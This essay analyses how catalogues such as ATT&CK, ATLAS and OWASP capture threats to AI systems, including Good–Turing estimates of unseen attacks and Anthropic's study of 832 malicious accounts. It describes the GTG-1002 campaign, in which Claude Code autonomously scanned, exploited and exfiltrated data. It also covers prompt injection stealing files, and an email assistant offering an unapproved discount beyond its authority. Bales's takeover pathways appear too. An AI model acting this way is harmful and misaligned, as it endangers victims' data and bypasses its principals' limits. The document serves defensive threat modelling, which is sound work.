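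The best framework's 65.3% is probably its average score divided by 3, not the share of threats it covers. Nguyen and colleagues used a three-point scale, expected an average of at least 2, and report an average of 1.231 for the weakest category. Those figures fit a scale from 1 to 3. If so, the best framework averaged 1.96, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the best framework would score 48%. This reading would also explain how Nguyen and colleagues can report that no framework covers a majority of any category.

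The way they made the list also affects the scores. Their prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, including in NIST's publications. This was a sensible way to avoid repetition, but it probably also removed many threats that existing frameworks handle well, which would lower the scores. Several of the remaining items overlap. At least four concern interfaces that hide from a user which tools the agents are about to run, so a framework with no advice on that problem loses points on each of them.

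Some of the items are still useful to a threat modeller. One is approval fatigue, which an attacker could exploit much as in the PR3TACK example, by waiting until people have stopped reading approval requests and then sending a harmful one. In the July file, MITRE's entry on flooding an AI system with junk data includes flooding people with agent actions to review. The entry covers the time this wastes but not the harmful request that gets through. MITRE has also added an entry, dated March 2026, on tricking an agent into endlessly delegating work to itself. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison dates from the same month.

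### Three threat-modelling methods on one system

A list can also be used to test threat-modelling methods. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three methods on a real product from a small or medium-sized company. The product, which resembles the email assistant, reads customers' emails and attachments, checks them, and writes a market report for each customer, using language models for part of the work. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

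The researchers searched the literature, narrowed 337 papers to eight, and chose three methods designed for systems of this kind. The AI-as-a-Service framework applies STRIDE to groups of assets such as data and models. ADMIn organises attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input. ThreatFinderAI is software that builds attack graphs using material from ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange.

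They then checked which of OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications each method had found. One risk, which concerns the numerical form in which some systems store text for searching, didn't apply to the product.

| OWASP's category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | – | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
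| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | – | – | – |
| Improper output handling | – | – | – |
| Excessive agency | – | – | – |
| System prompt leakage | – | – | – |
| Misinformation | – | – | – |
| Total, out of nine | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A team using all three methods would have found no more categories than a team using ADMIn alone. The omission of excessive agency is particularly unfortunate because that category is the most likely to make the email assistant's developers ask why the program can send any file to any address.

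The study covered one product, and the researchers had to judge which OWASP category each threat belonged to. They left a category blank when the match was unclear, so the methods may have received too little credit. Seven members of the product's development team rated the methods after reading a report on the results, without using the methods themselves. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on every question, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". Their ratings are only weak evidence about how the methods would work in practice.

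A more basic problem is that the score is circular. If a method had revealed a danger that OWASP doesn't list, the researchers would have had no row in which to record it, and the method's total would have stayed the same. Nine out of nine would show only that a method finds what OWASP's contributors had already thought of. The problem is worse for ThreatFinderAI because some of the information it uses comes from another OWASP project, although this didn't help it find more categories than ADMIn.

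A method that misses excessive agency has missed a real risk, even if OWASP's list is incomplete. The scores are therefore good evidence that these methods have gaps. A high score would have been poor evidence that a method had no gaps, because the list may omit risks that the method also misses.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

Comparing lists cannot reveal an attack that is missing from all of them. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest, because they will miss some. They can still estimate how many they have missed from how often they have seen the rare ones. If most species in the sample have turned up many times, few are probably left to find, whereas a sample full of species seen only once suggests many more.

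The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a firm has recorded n attacks and assigned each to a technique, and f1 of those techniques appear exactly once, the chance that the next attack uses a technique the firm has never seen is about f1/n. This is because f1 of the n recorded attacks used a technique that appears nowhere else in the record, so an attack removed at random has an f1/n chance of using a technique absent from the rest. The next attack has about the same chance of using a technique absent from the full record.

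The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate how many techniques remain unseen. If f1 techniques have been seen exactly once and f2 exactly twice, the number unseen is at least about f1²/(2·f2).

The proof assumes that technique i appears λᵢ times on average in a record of this length, and that its appearances follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events. The chances that it appears zero times, once and twice are then e^(−λᵢ), λᵢ·e^(−λᵢ) and λᵢ²·e^(−λᵢ)/2. Adding each of these over all techniques gives the expected values of f0 (the number unseen), f1 and f2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f1² is at most 2·f0·f2, so f0 is at least f1²/(2·f2), which is Chao's formula. The two sides are equal only when every technique is equally common. Since some attacks are far more popular than others, the true number unseen is usually higher than the formula gives.

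Suppose the firm has recorded 100 attacks that used 40 techniques, of which 12 appeared once and 6 appeared twice. The chance that the next attack uses a new technique is about 12/100, or 12%. The number of unseen techniques is at least about 12²/(2 × 6), or 12. A catalogue of the firm's 40 techniques would therefore contain at most about 77% of the techniques in use (40 of 52) but cover about 88% of attacks. The two coverage figures differ because the missing techniques are rare.

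Chao's estimate is unstable with so few observations. If two of the techniques seen once had each been seen once more, f1 would be 10 and f2 would be 8, and the estimate would fall from 12 unseen techniques to about 6. If two of those seen twice had been seen only once, it would rise to about 24. An analyst could change the estimate that much just by classifying a few attacks differently, such as by merging indirect and triggered prompt injection.

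### When the estimates fail

Both formulas assume that the observations are independent samples from a fixed mix of techniques. The three methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested aren't independent, because they share a good deal, including data flow diagrams and the same standard attacks on machine learning. If each method counts as one round of searching, no category turned up in exactly one round and one category, prompt injection, turned up in exactly two. Chao's formula therefore gives 0²/2, or no unseen categories, although OWASP's list has five that all three methods missed. Four categories are far too few for a reliable estimate, but an estimate that is too low fits with the overlap between the methods. They tend to miss the same things, so agreement between them is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

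Selective reporting is a bigger problem, because an attack enters the public record only if the victim notices it and tells someone, and someone thinks it worth writing up. An attack that only increases a firm's computing bill may go unnoticed. MITRE grades all three of its sub-techniques for running up costs as only Feasible, which could mean that attackers don't bother with them or that victims pay the larger bill without reporting an attack. Neither estimator can detect this bias, because a technique that nobody notices has no effect on f1 or f2.

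Researchers also prefer to publish what is new. If they write up only the first example of each technique in the invented case, the 100 attacks become 40 reports, each on a different technique. Good–Turing then gives a 100% chance that the next report will describe something new, which may be true of reports but is far too high for attacks. Chao's formula fails because it divides by f2, which is now zero. A common variant that avoids this problem gives 780 unseen techniques, compared with 12 from the full record.

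This makes the estimators unsuitable for most of the public data. More than half of the 93 threats that Foundjem and colleagues collected came from the research literature, so the collection partly reflects what researchers find publishable. Counting the techniques in ATLAS's case studies would raise a similar problem, since MITRE has more reason to add a case that illustrates something new than a tenth example of something familiar. News coverage can have the opposite effect. If journalists report every fraud that involves a cloned voice and ignore stranger attacks, the record will contain many repeats and few techniques seen only once, so it will look more complete than it is.

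One campaign can also count as many observations. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 involved about 30 organisations. If 30 of the firm's 100 recorded attacks had come from a single campaign using one technique, they would reflect one attacker's choice. Counting them once would leave 71 observations. If nobody else had used that technique, f1 would rise to 13, and the chance of something new would rise from 12% to 18%.

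Adaptation is the hardest problem, because attackers read security reports and change their techniques in response. As the firm gets better at blocking known attacks, its record of past attacks becomes a less reliable guide to future ones. Suppose the firm responds to its 100 attacks by blocking the techniques behind 60 of them. If half of the attackers who would have used those techniques switch to something the firm hasn't seen, about 30 of the next 100 attacks will be new for that reason, in addition to the 12 expected from the Good–Turing estimate.

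The system also changes. On 31 July 2026 MITRE added a technique for tampering with the templates that turn a conversation into a prompt. Some file formats now package these templates with the model, and nobody could have used the technique on a system that didn't. Similarly, if the email assistant's developers let it make payments, attackers gain options that last year's record could not have contained and that no formula can count from it.

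The estimators work better when the person doing the counting also controls the sampling. In software testing, Marcel Böhme and others have applied them to *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program many automatically generated inputs and checks for new behaviour. The tester can use Good–Turing to judge whether it's worth continuing. But many fuzzers adapt by learning from inputs that have already produced new behaviour, and Böhme and his colleagues found that estimators which assume a fixed mix of inputs can then substantially underestimate the remaining risk.

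The email assistant's developers could run a similar test by keeping the model fixed, generating hostile messages at random with a program that doesn't learn from the results, and classifying each successful attack by technique. If three techniques had each worked only once in 1,000 successful attacks, the chance that the next success would use a new technique would be about 0.3%. This estimate wouldn't cover messages that a stranger could write but the program can't generate.

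## What a list of techniques cannot express

If the email assistant's developers catalogued every technique that works on it, they would still not have a complete threat model, because the techniques are only part of what makes an attack harmful.

Harm depends partly on how the steps combine. The stranger's sentence makes the assistant search the files for "merger" and then send him a message. If the assistant sends the message before searching, he gets an empty email. Both cases involve an injection, a search and a sent message, so a list of the techniques used would be the same for both.

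The threat also depends on who or what acts. The merger files might leave the company because a stranger asked for them, because the employee attached the wrong document, or because the assistant decided that a customer needed them. The outgoing email could be identical in all three cases, but the company would prevent a repeat in quite different ways and would expect some of these leaks to be much more common than others.

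Speed matters because defences take time. If the firm's security staff look at an alarm within an hour, they can stop an intruder who needs two days to find the files, but not an agent that needs ten minutes. Scale matters because an attack that works on five thousand firms in one morning is far worse than an attack on one, although it may not need any extra techniques.

Finally, the setting determines what an attack can reach. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and at the security company Forcepoint found web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. One page included the full details of a PayPal payment for an agent to make. The same page could attack an AI that can only summarise pages, which Forcepoint rates as low-risk, or one that can send emails, run commands or make payments, which Forcepoint rates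 as a high-impact target.

If two attacks use the same techniques but do different amounts of harm, a harm rating based only on the techniques will be wrong for at least one of them, however many entries the catalogue has. This proves that a list of techniques leaves something out, but not that the omission often matters.

Listing combinations of techniques as well would make a catalogue far longer. ATT&CK's 227 techniques for company networks make 51,302 ordered pairs and about 11.5 million ordered triples. Most of these would make no sense as attacks, but somebody would have to go through them to find the ones that do. The theft of the merger files takes six steps, and there are far more possible sequences of that length.

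### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Anthropic has data on how much a list of techniques leaves out in practice. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques it used to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, all of which fitted a category. The observations covered all 14 of that version's tactics and 482 different techniques and sub-techniques.

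Most of the accounts used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prepare attacks. About 560 (67%) used it for help with malware, and 65% used it to disguise code or files. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network.

To compare the accounts, Guru and colleagues gave each a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It is the sum of three parts:

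- *Threat* (up to 35 points) covers how clear the attacker's intent is, how skilled he seems and how he tries to avoid detection.
- *Vulnerability* (up to 35 points) covers how far the model could help with the harm he wants, and how much the interface lets it do automatically.
- *Impact* (up to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead because they wanted to notice people who had built working malware but not yet used it. Such a person's account could score 70 with no impact. They warn that the scores therefore don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

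The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. Its correlation with the scores was only 0.27, so a straight-line relationship accounts for about 7% of the variation in them. Technical skill was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

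GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

Guru and colleagues think the campaign stood out because of its *scaffolding*, the software the operators built around the model. They ran Claude Code on a machine set up for hacking and connected it to open-source tools it could operate directly. The model scanned dozens of services on the internet. It exploited a flaw in a public web server to reach a victim's internal cloud systems, collected keys and access tokens there, and used them to move further in. It chose what to probe next without waiting for an operator and packaged tens of thousands of the victim's records for removal. People set the overall strategy and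 directed the final download.

Someone who asked Claude for one script at a time and ran each by hand could have produced much the same list of techniques. ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI that runs an attack through many stages, decides in real time where to go next, or acts with no human involved. Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK needs identifiers for these behaviours.

### What the study can support

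The correlation is good evidence against counting techniques, which is a crude way to use a list, but much weaker evidence against lists themselves, because it mattered which techniques an account used. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. Some techniques, including remote logins and packing up stolen data, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk attackers as in the whole group. GTG-1002 used both, so an analyst who knew only the campaign's 30 techniques would have had some reason to worry. Guru and colleagues expect this signal to fade as more attackers use AI inside victims' networks.

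The count of techniques also includes only those people used Claude for, so a skilled intruder who did most of the work himself would appear to have used few. That could make the correlation weaker than it would be if the count covered whole attacks.

The score of 100 also doesn't show that GTG-1002 was dangerous because of its orchestration, because ARiES has no separate points for orchestration. A state-sponsored group that broke into government systems with Claude Code would score highly for intent, interface and impact even if its operators had directed every step themselves. Guru and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but it comes from their detailed knowledge of the campaign rather than from the score.

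Anthropic invented ARiES, and Claude graded one part of it, the attackers' technical skill. Guru and colleagues removed that part as a check, and the ranking of the accounts hardly changed (rank correlation 0.96). A harder test would be to compare the scores with the damage attackers went on to do. ARiES also adds points for using agentic tools such as Claude Code, which 80% of the accounts used, so a high score partly reflects a prior judgement that such tools are dangerous.

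The perfect fit with ATT&CK is only weak evidence that the catalogue is complete. Guru and colleagues were looking for techniques to match to it, so they were unlikely to record behaviour that has no identifier, such as an AI choosing its next target. But even a complete list would leave out how GTG-1002's steps fitted together.

Anthropic selected the 832 accounts from those it had caught among its own users, choosing the ones with enough detail to classify. The data therefore excludes people who used another company's model or ran an open one on their own computers, and anyone careful enough to reveal little.

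That selection makes the trend especially hard to interpret. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are doing riskier things with AI, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose Anthropic catches 400 low-risk attackers and 200 higher-risk ones in the first half, a higher-risk share of 33%. If its investigators then get better at finding higher-risk attackers and catch 500 of them, along with another 400 low-risk ones, the share rises to 56% even if attackers behave as before.

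Guru and colleagues also report that attackers' use of Claude to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while their use of it for phishing fell by 8.6%. This is some evidence of a real change in what attackers asked for, although better detection of people already inside networks would produce similar figures. The study also can't support its claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because a selected sample shows only the proportions within it.

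### What version 20 of ATT&CK added

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across ATT&CK's tactics and cover autonomous behaviour that links techniques. Anthropic says it has been discussing such changes with MITRE. *Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, argues that ATLAS already exists and should evolve instead. This holds for the jailbreak in the GTG-1002 campaign, which belongs in ATLAS, but not for the break-ins, which belong in ATT&CK.

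MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK in October 2026, four months after Anthropic's study. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks three techniques as new: Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection, both under Execution, and Anti-Automation Evasion, under Stealth. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), also mentions data theft through AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, which attackers use to bypass multi-factor authentication.

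None of these is orchestration, and the remaining additions seem to leave little room for it. MITRE's totals rose by five techniques and four sub-techniques between April and October, which matches Rees's count of nine additions. Rees shows three new techniques and four new sub-techniques: two under Anti-Automation Evasion, one under Stage Capabilities and one under Disable or Modify Tools. If the two thefts in the Japanese report are the other two techniques, all nine additions are accounted for. This evidence is indirect, since MITRE could have retired one entry while adding another, but it suggests that version 20 does not include what Guru and colleagues asked for.

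The additions are still useful, because a company can now record the stranger's message in ATT&CK as well as in ATLAS. But each new entry, like the old ones, describes something an attacker does at one point in an attack.

PT Security's *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a vendor's account of the previous version of ATT&CK, explains that MITRE focuses on behaviour rather than tools because AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but leaves the underlying actions the same. This is a good reason not to create an AI version of every technique. A firm that can detect the use of a stolen key can do so whether a person or a model is using it. But focusing on behaviour does little to address speed, because the firm can detect the key's use and still respond too late.

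An identifier for orchestration would let researchers mark and count the campaigns in which an AI chose the steps, and check whether those campaigns do more harm than others. But a defender who saw the label would still not know which steps the AI had linked, or in what order.

### Recording the order with Attack Flow

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense already maintains a tool, Attack Flow, for recording the order of techniques in an attack. Defenders use it to turn the evidence from an incident into a connected sequence and to explain that sequence to engineers and executives. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) gives it as an example of how analysts and incident responders communicate "in the words and pictures of ATT&CK".

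A flow for the theft of the merger files would have arrows from the injection to the file search, from the search to the files, and from the files to the outgoing message. It would show that the message does no harm unless the search comes first. If the analyst added times, it would also show whether the staff ever had a chance to step in.

The order matters for detection too. *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* (Beckwith, 2026) argues that single techniques are weak signals because ordinary administrators do the same things, so defenders should look at sequence and timing. Suppose a firm's administrators log in to other machines 500 times a day, list user accounts 50 times and compress folders 200 times. Separate alarms for these actions would go off 750 times a day, and people would soon stop reading them. An alarm for one account that does all three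 in that order within ten minutes might go off once or twice. An intruder who knew about the alarm could avoid it by waiting between steps, but would lose speed, which is much of the benefit of using AI.

Attack Flow therefore addresses much of the objection about combinations. But flows built from incident evidence show how attackers have combined techniques in the past, and an analyst who wants to know what attackers could try next still needs something like a fault tree.

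Flows also need maintenance. Bergeron and Robbins note that tools built on ATT&CK are usually tied to the version current at the time. Anyone who drew a flow with a Defense Evasion step before April 2026 now has to decide whether that step is Stealth or Defense Impairment.

### Harm without an attacker

A tactic is an attacker's aim, so neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS has a natural place for harm that nobody intended. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) discusses such harm at length. It follows earlier researchers in separating the misuse of AI from accidents and from systemic harms.

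His accidents include ordinary failures, such as a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. They also include cases in which an AI competently pursues a goal that people would not want it to have, as long as no human intended the harm. An agent that exceeds its authority can fit this description without malfunctioning. Suppose the employee tells the email assistant to get a customer's signature by Friday. The assistant finds in the files that the firm once gave this customer a 20% discount, offers it again, and gets the signature. The employee isn't allowed to grant discounts and never mentioned one. The assistant ran one search and sent one email, both with her permissions. ATLAS has entries for an agent's use of tools, but they describe what an attacker makes the agent do.

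Lists of techniques do help when an agent exceeds its authority in the way an intruder would, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The discount is a harder case because nothing the assistant did looks like an attack. The firm would need a rule about its own business, such as one requiring approval for any message that offers a price.

*Systemic harms* come from the actions of many people and organisations, with no single event or culprit. If every firm in an industry uses an AI assistant to answer its mail, they will all get more mail and rely on the assistant more. After a few years, employees may no longer know what their firms have agreed to. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, and a firm that went back to reading everything itself would fall behind. Bales describes the same process on a much larger scale, in which groups that hand decisions to AI outcompete groups that don't, until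 AI systems make most of the decisions that shape society. Those systems may serve narrow interests or pursue things that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing.

Bales writes mainly about how different harms affect each other. In his *polycrisis* model, AI causes several kinds of harm at once, they interact so that the total is much greater than the sum of the harms each would do alone, and the result is a catastrophe.

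The general mechanism he suggests is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. A run of emergencies can exhaust the institutions that have to respond. Rich people, who have much of the power to act, may be sheltered from the damage, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Two of his examples are the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and Covid, which at its worst left the country's health systems with little spare capacity. A similar cyberattack at the height of the pandemic would probably have done far more harm.

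Bales describes three ways in which this could end in catastrophe: a few people or countries could gain lasting control, humans could lose control to competing AI systems, or a power-seeking AI could take over a society too weakened to stop it. He calls these pathways speculative and argues only that they are plausible enough to investigate. He acknowledges that harms can also limit each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents worse ones, but he chooses to concentrate on cases in which things go badly. His paper therefore gives no reason to expect that interactions make things worse on balance. The mechanism is still worth taking seriously, partly because researchers can study it on a smaller scale, for example by checking whether hospitals already dealing with one emergency cope worse with a cyberattack.

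### What a catalogue of risks gains and loses

A catalogue of risks, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, can include the unauthorised discount and the unread mail. Some frameworks combine risks and techniques. Chang and colleagues, for example, put attacks and content failures, such as harmful or deceptive outputs, in the same taxonomy. A team using a framework like theirs can record that the assistant misled a customer, whether or not anyone tricked it.

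What such an entry usually lacks is a mechanism.

| What happens | In a catalogue of techniques | In a catalogue of risks | What the analyst still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger steals the merger files | Several techniques, with defences | Loss of confidential information | How the steps fit together in this product |
| The assistant offers a discount that nobody approved | Nothing that fits well | An AI acts beyond its authority | Why the model did it, and where a person could have stopped it |
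| Firms stop knowing what their assistants have agreed to | Nothing | People lose control over decisions | What would count as too far, and who could reverse it |

An analyst can still use an entry from a catalogue of risks as the top event of a fault tree.

Catalogues of risks have the same trouble with combinations as catalogues of techniques. Bales discusses seven kinds of harm: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and unemployment, and concentrated wealth and power. These make 21 pairs and 120 combinations of two or more, and his argument depends on the combinations. The number seven is a matter of convenience. Bales points out that one could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as separate harms, although this wouldn't be useful.

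### What lists still do well

The study that criticises ATT&CK may also be the strongest evidence of its value. Shared names let Guru and colleagues easily add up the results of 832 summaries and see that attackers were using Claude less for phishing and more for finding accounts inside networks. They also let the telecoms company Verizon use some of the results in its own 2026 report on data breaches. MITRE (2026) was fair to describe the catalogue as "a common language" when it set up an advisory council for ATT&CK.

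Common names also make it possible to compare incidents. Guru and colleagues could see that GTG-1002 used an unremarkable number of techniques only by describing it in the same terms as hundreds of other accounts. That finding gave them a reason to look at how its operators had combined the techniques.

Rees calls ATT&CK "a vocabulary, not a checklist", but it is also useful as a checklist, as long as nobody treats completing it as proof of safety. People who know a system well can still overlook a simple, familiar attack, like the repeated sales reports in Hernan and colleagues' example.
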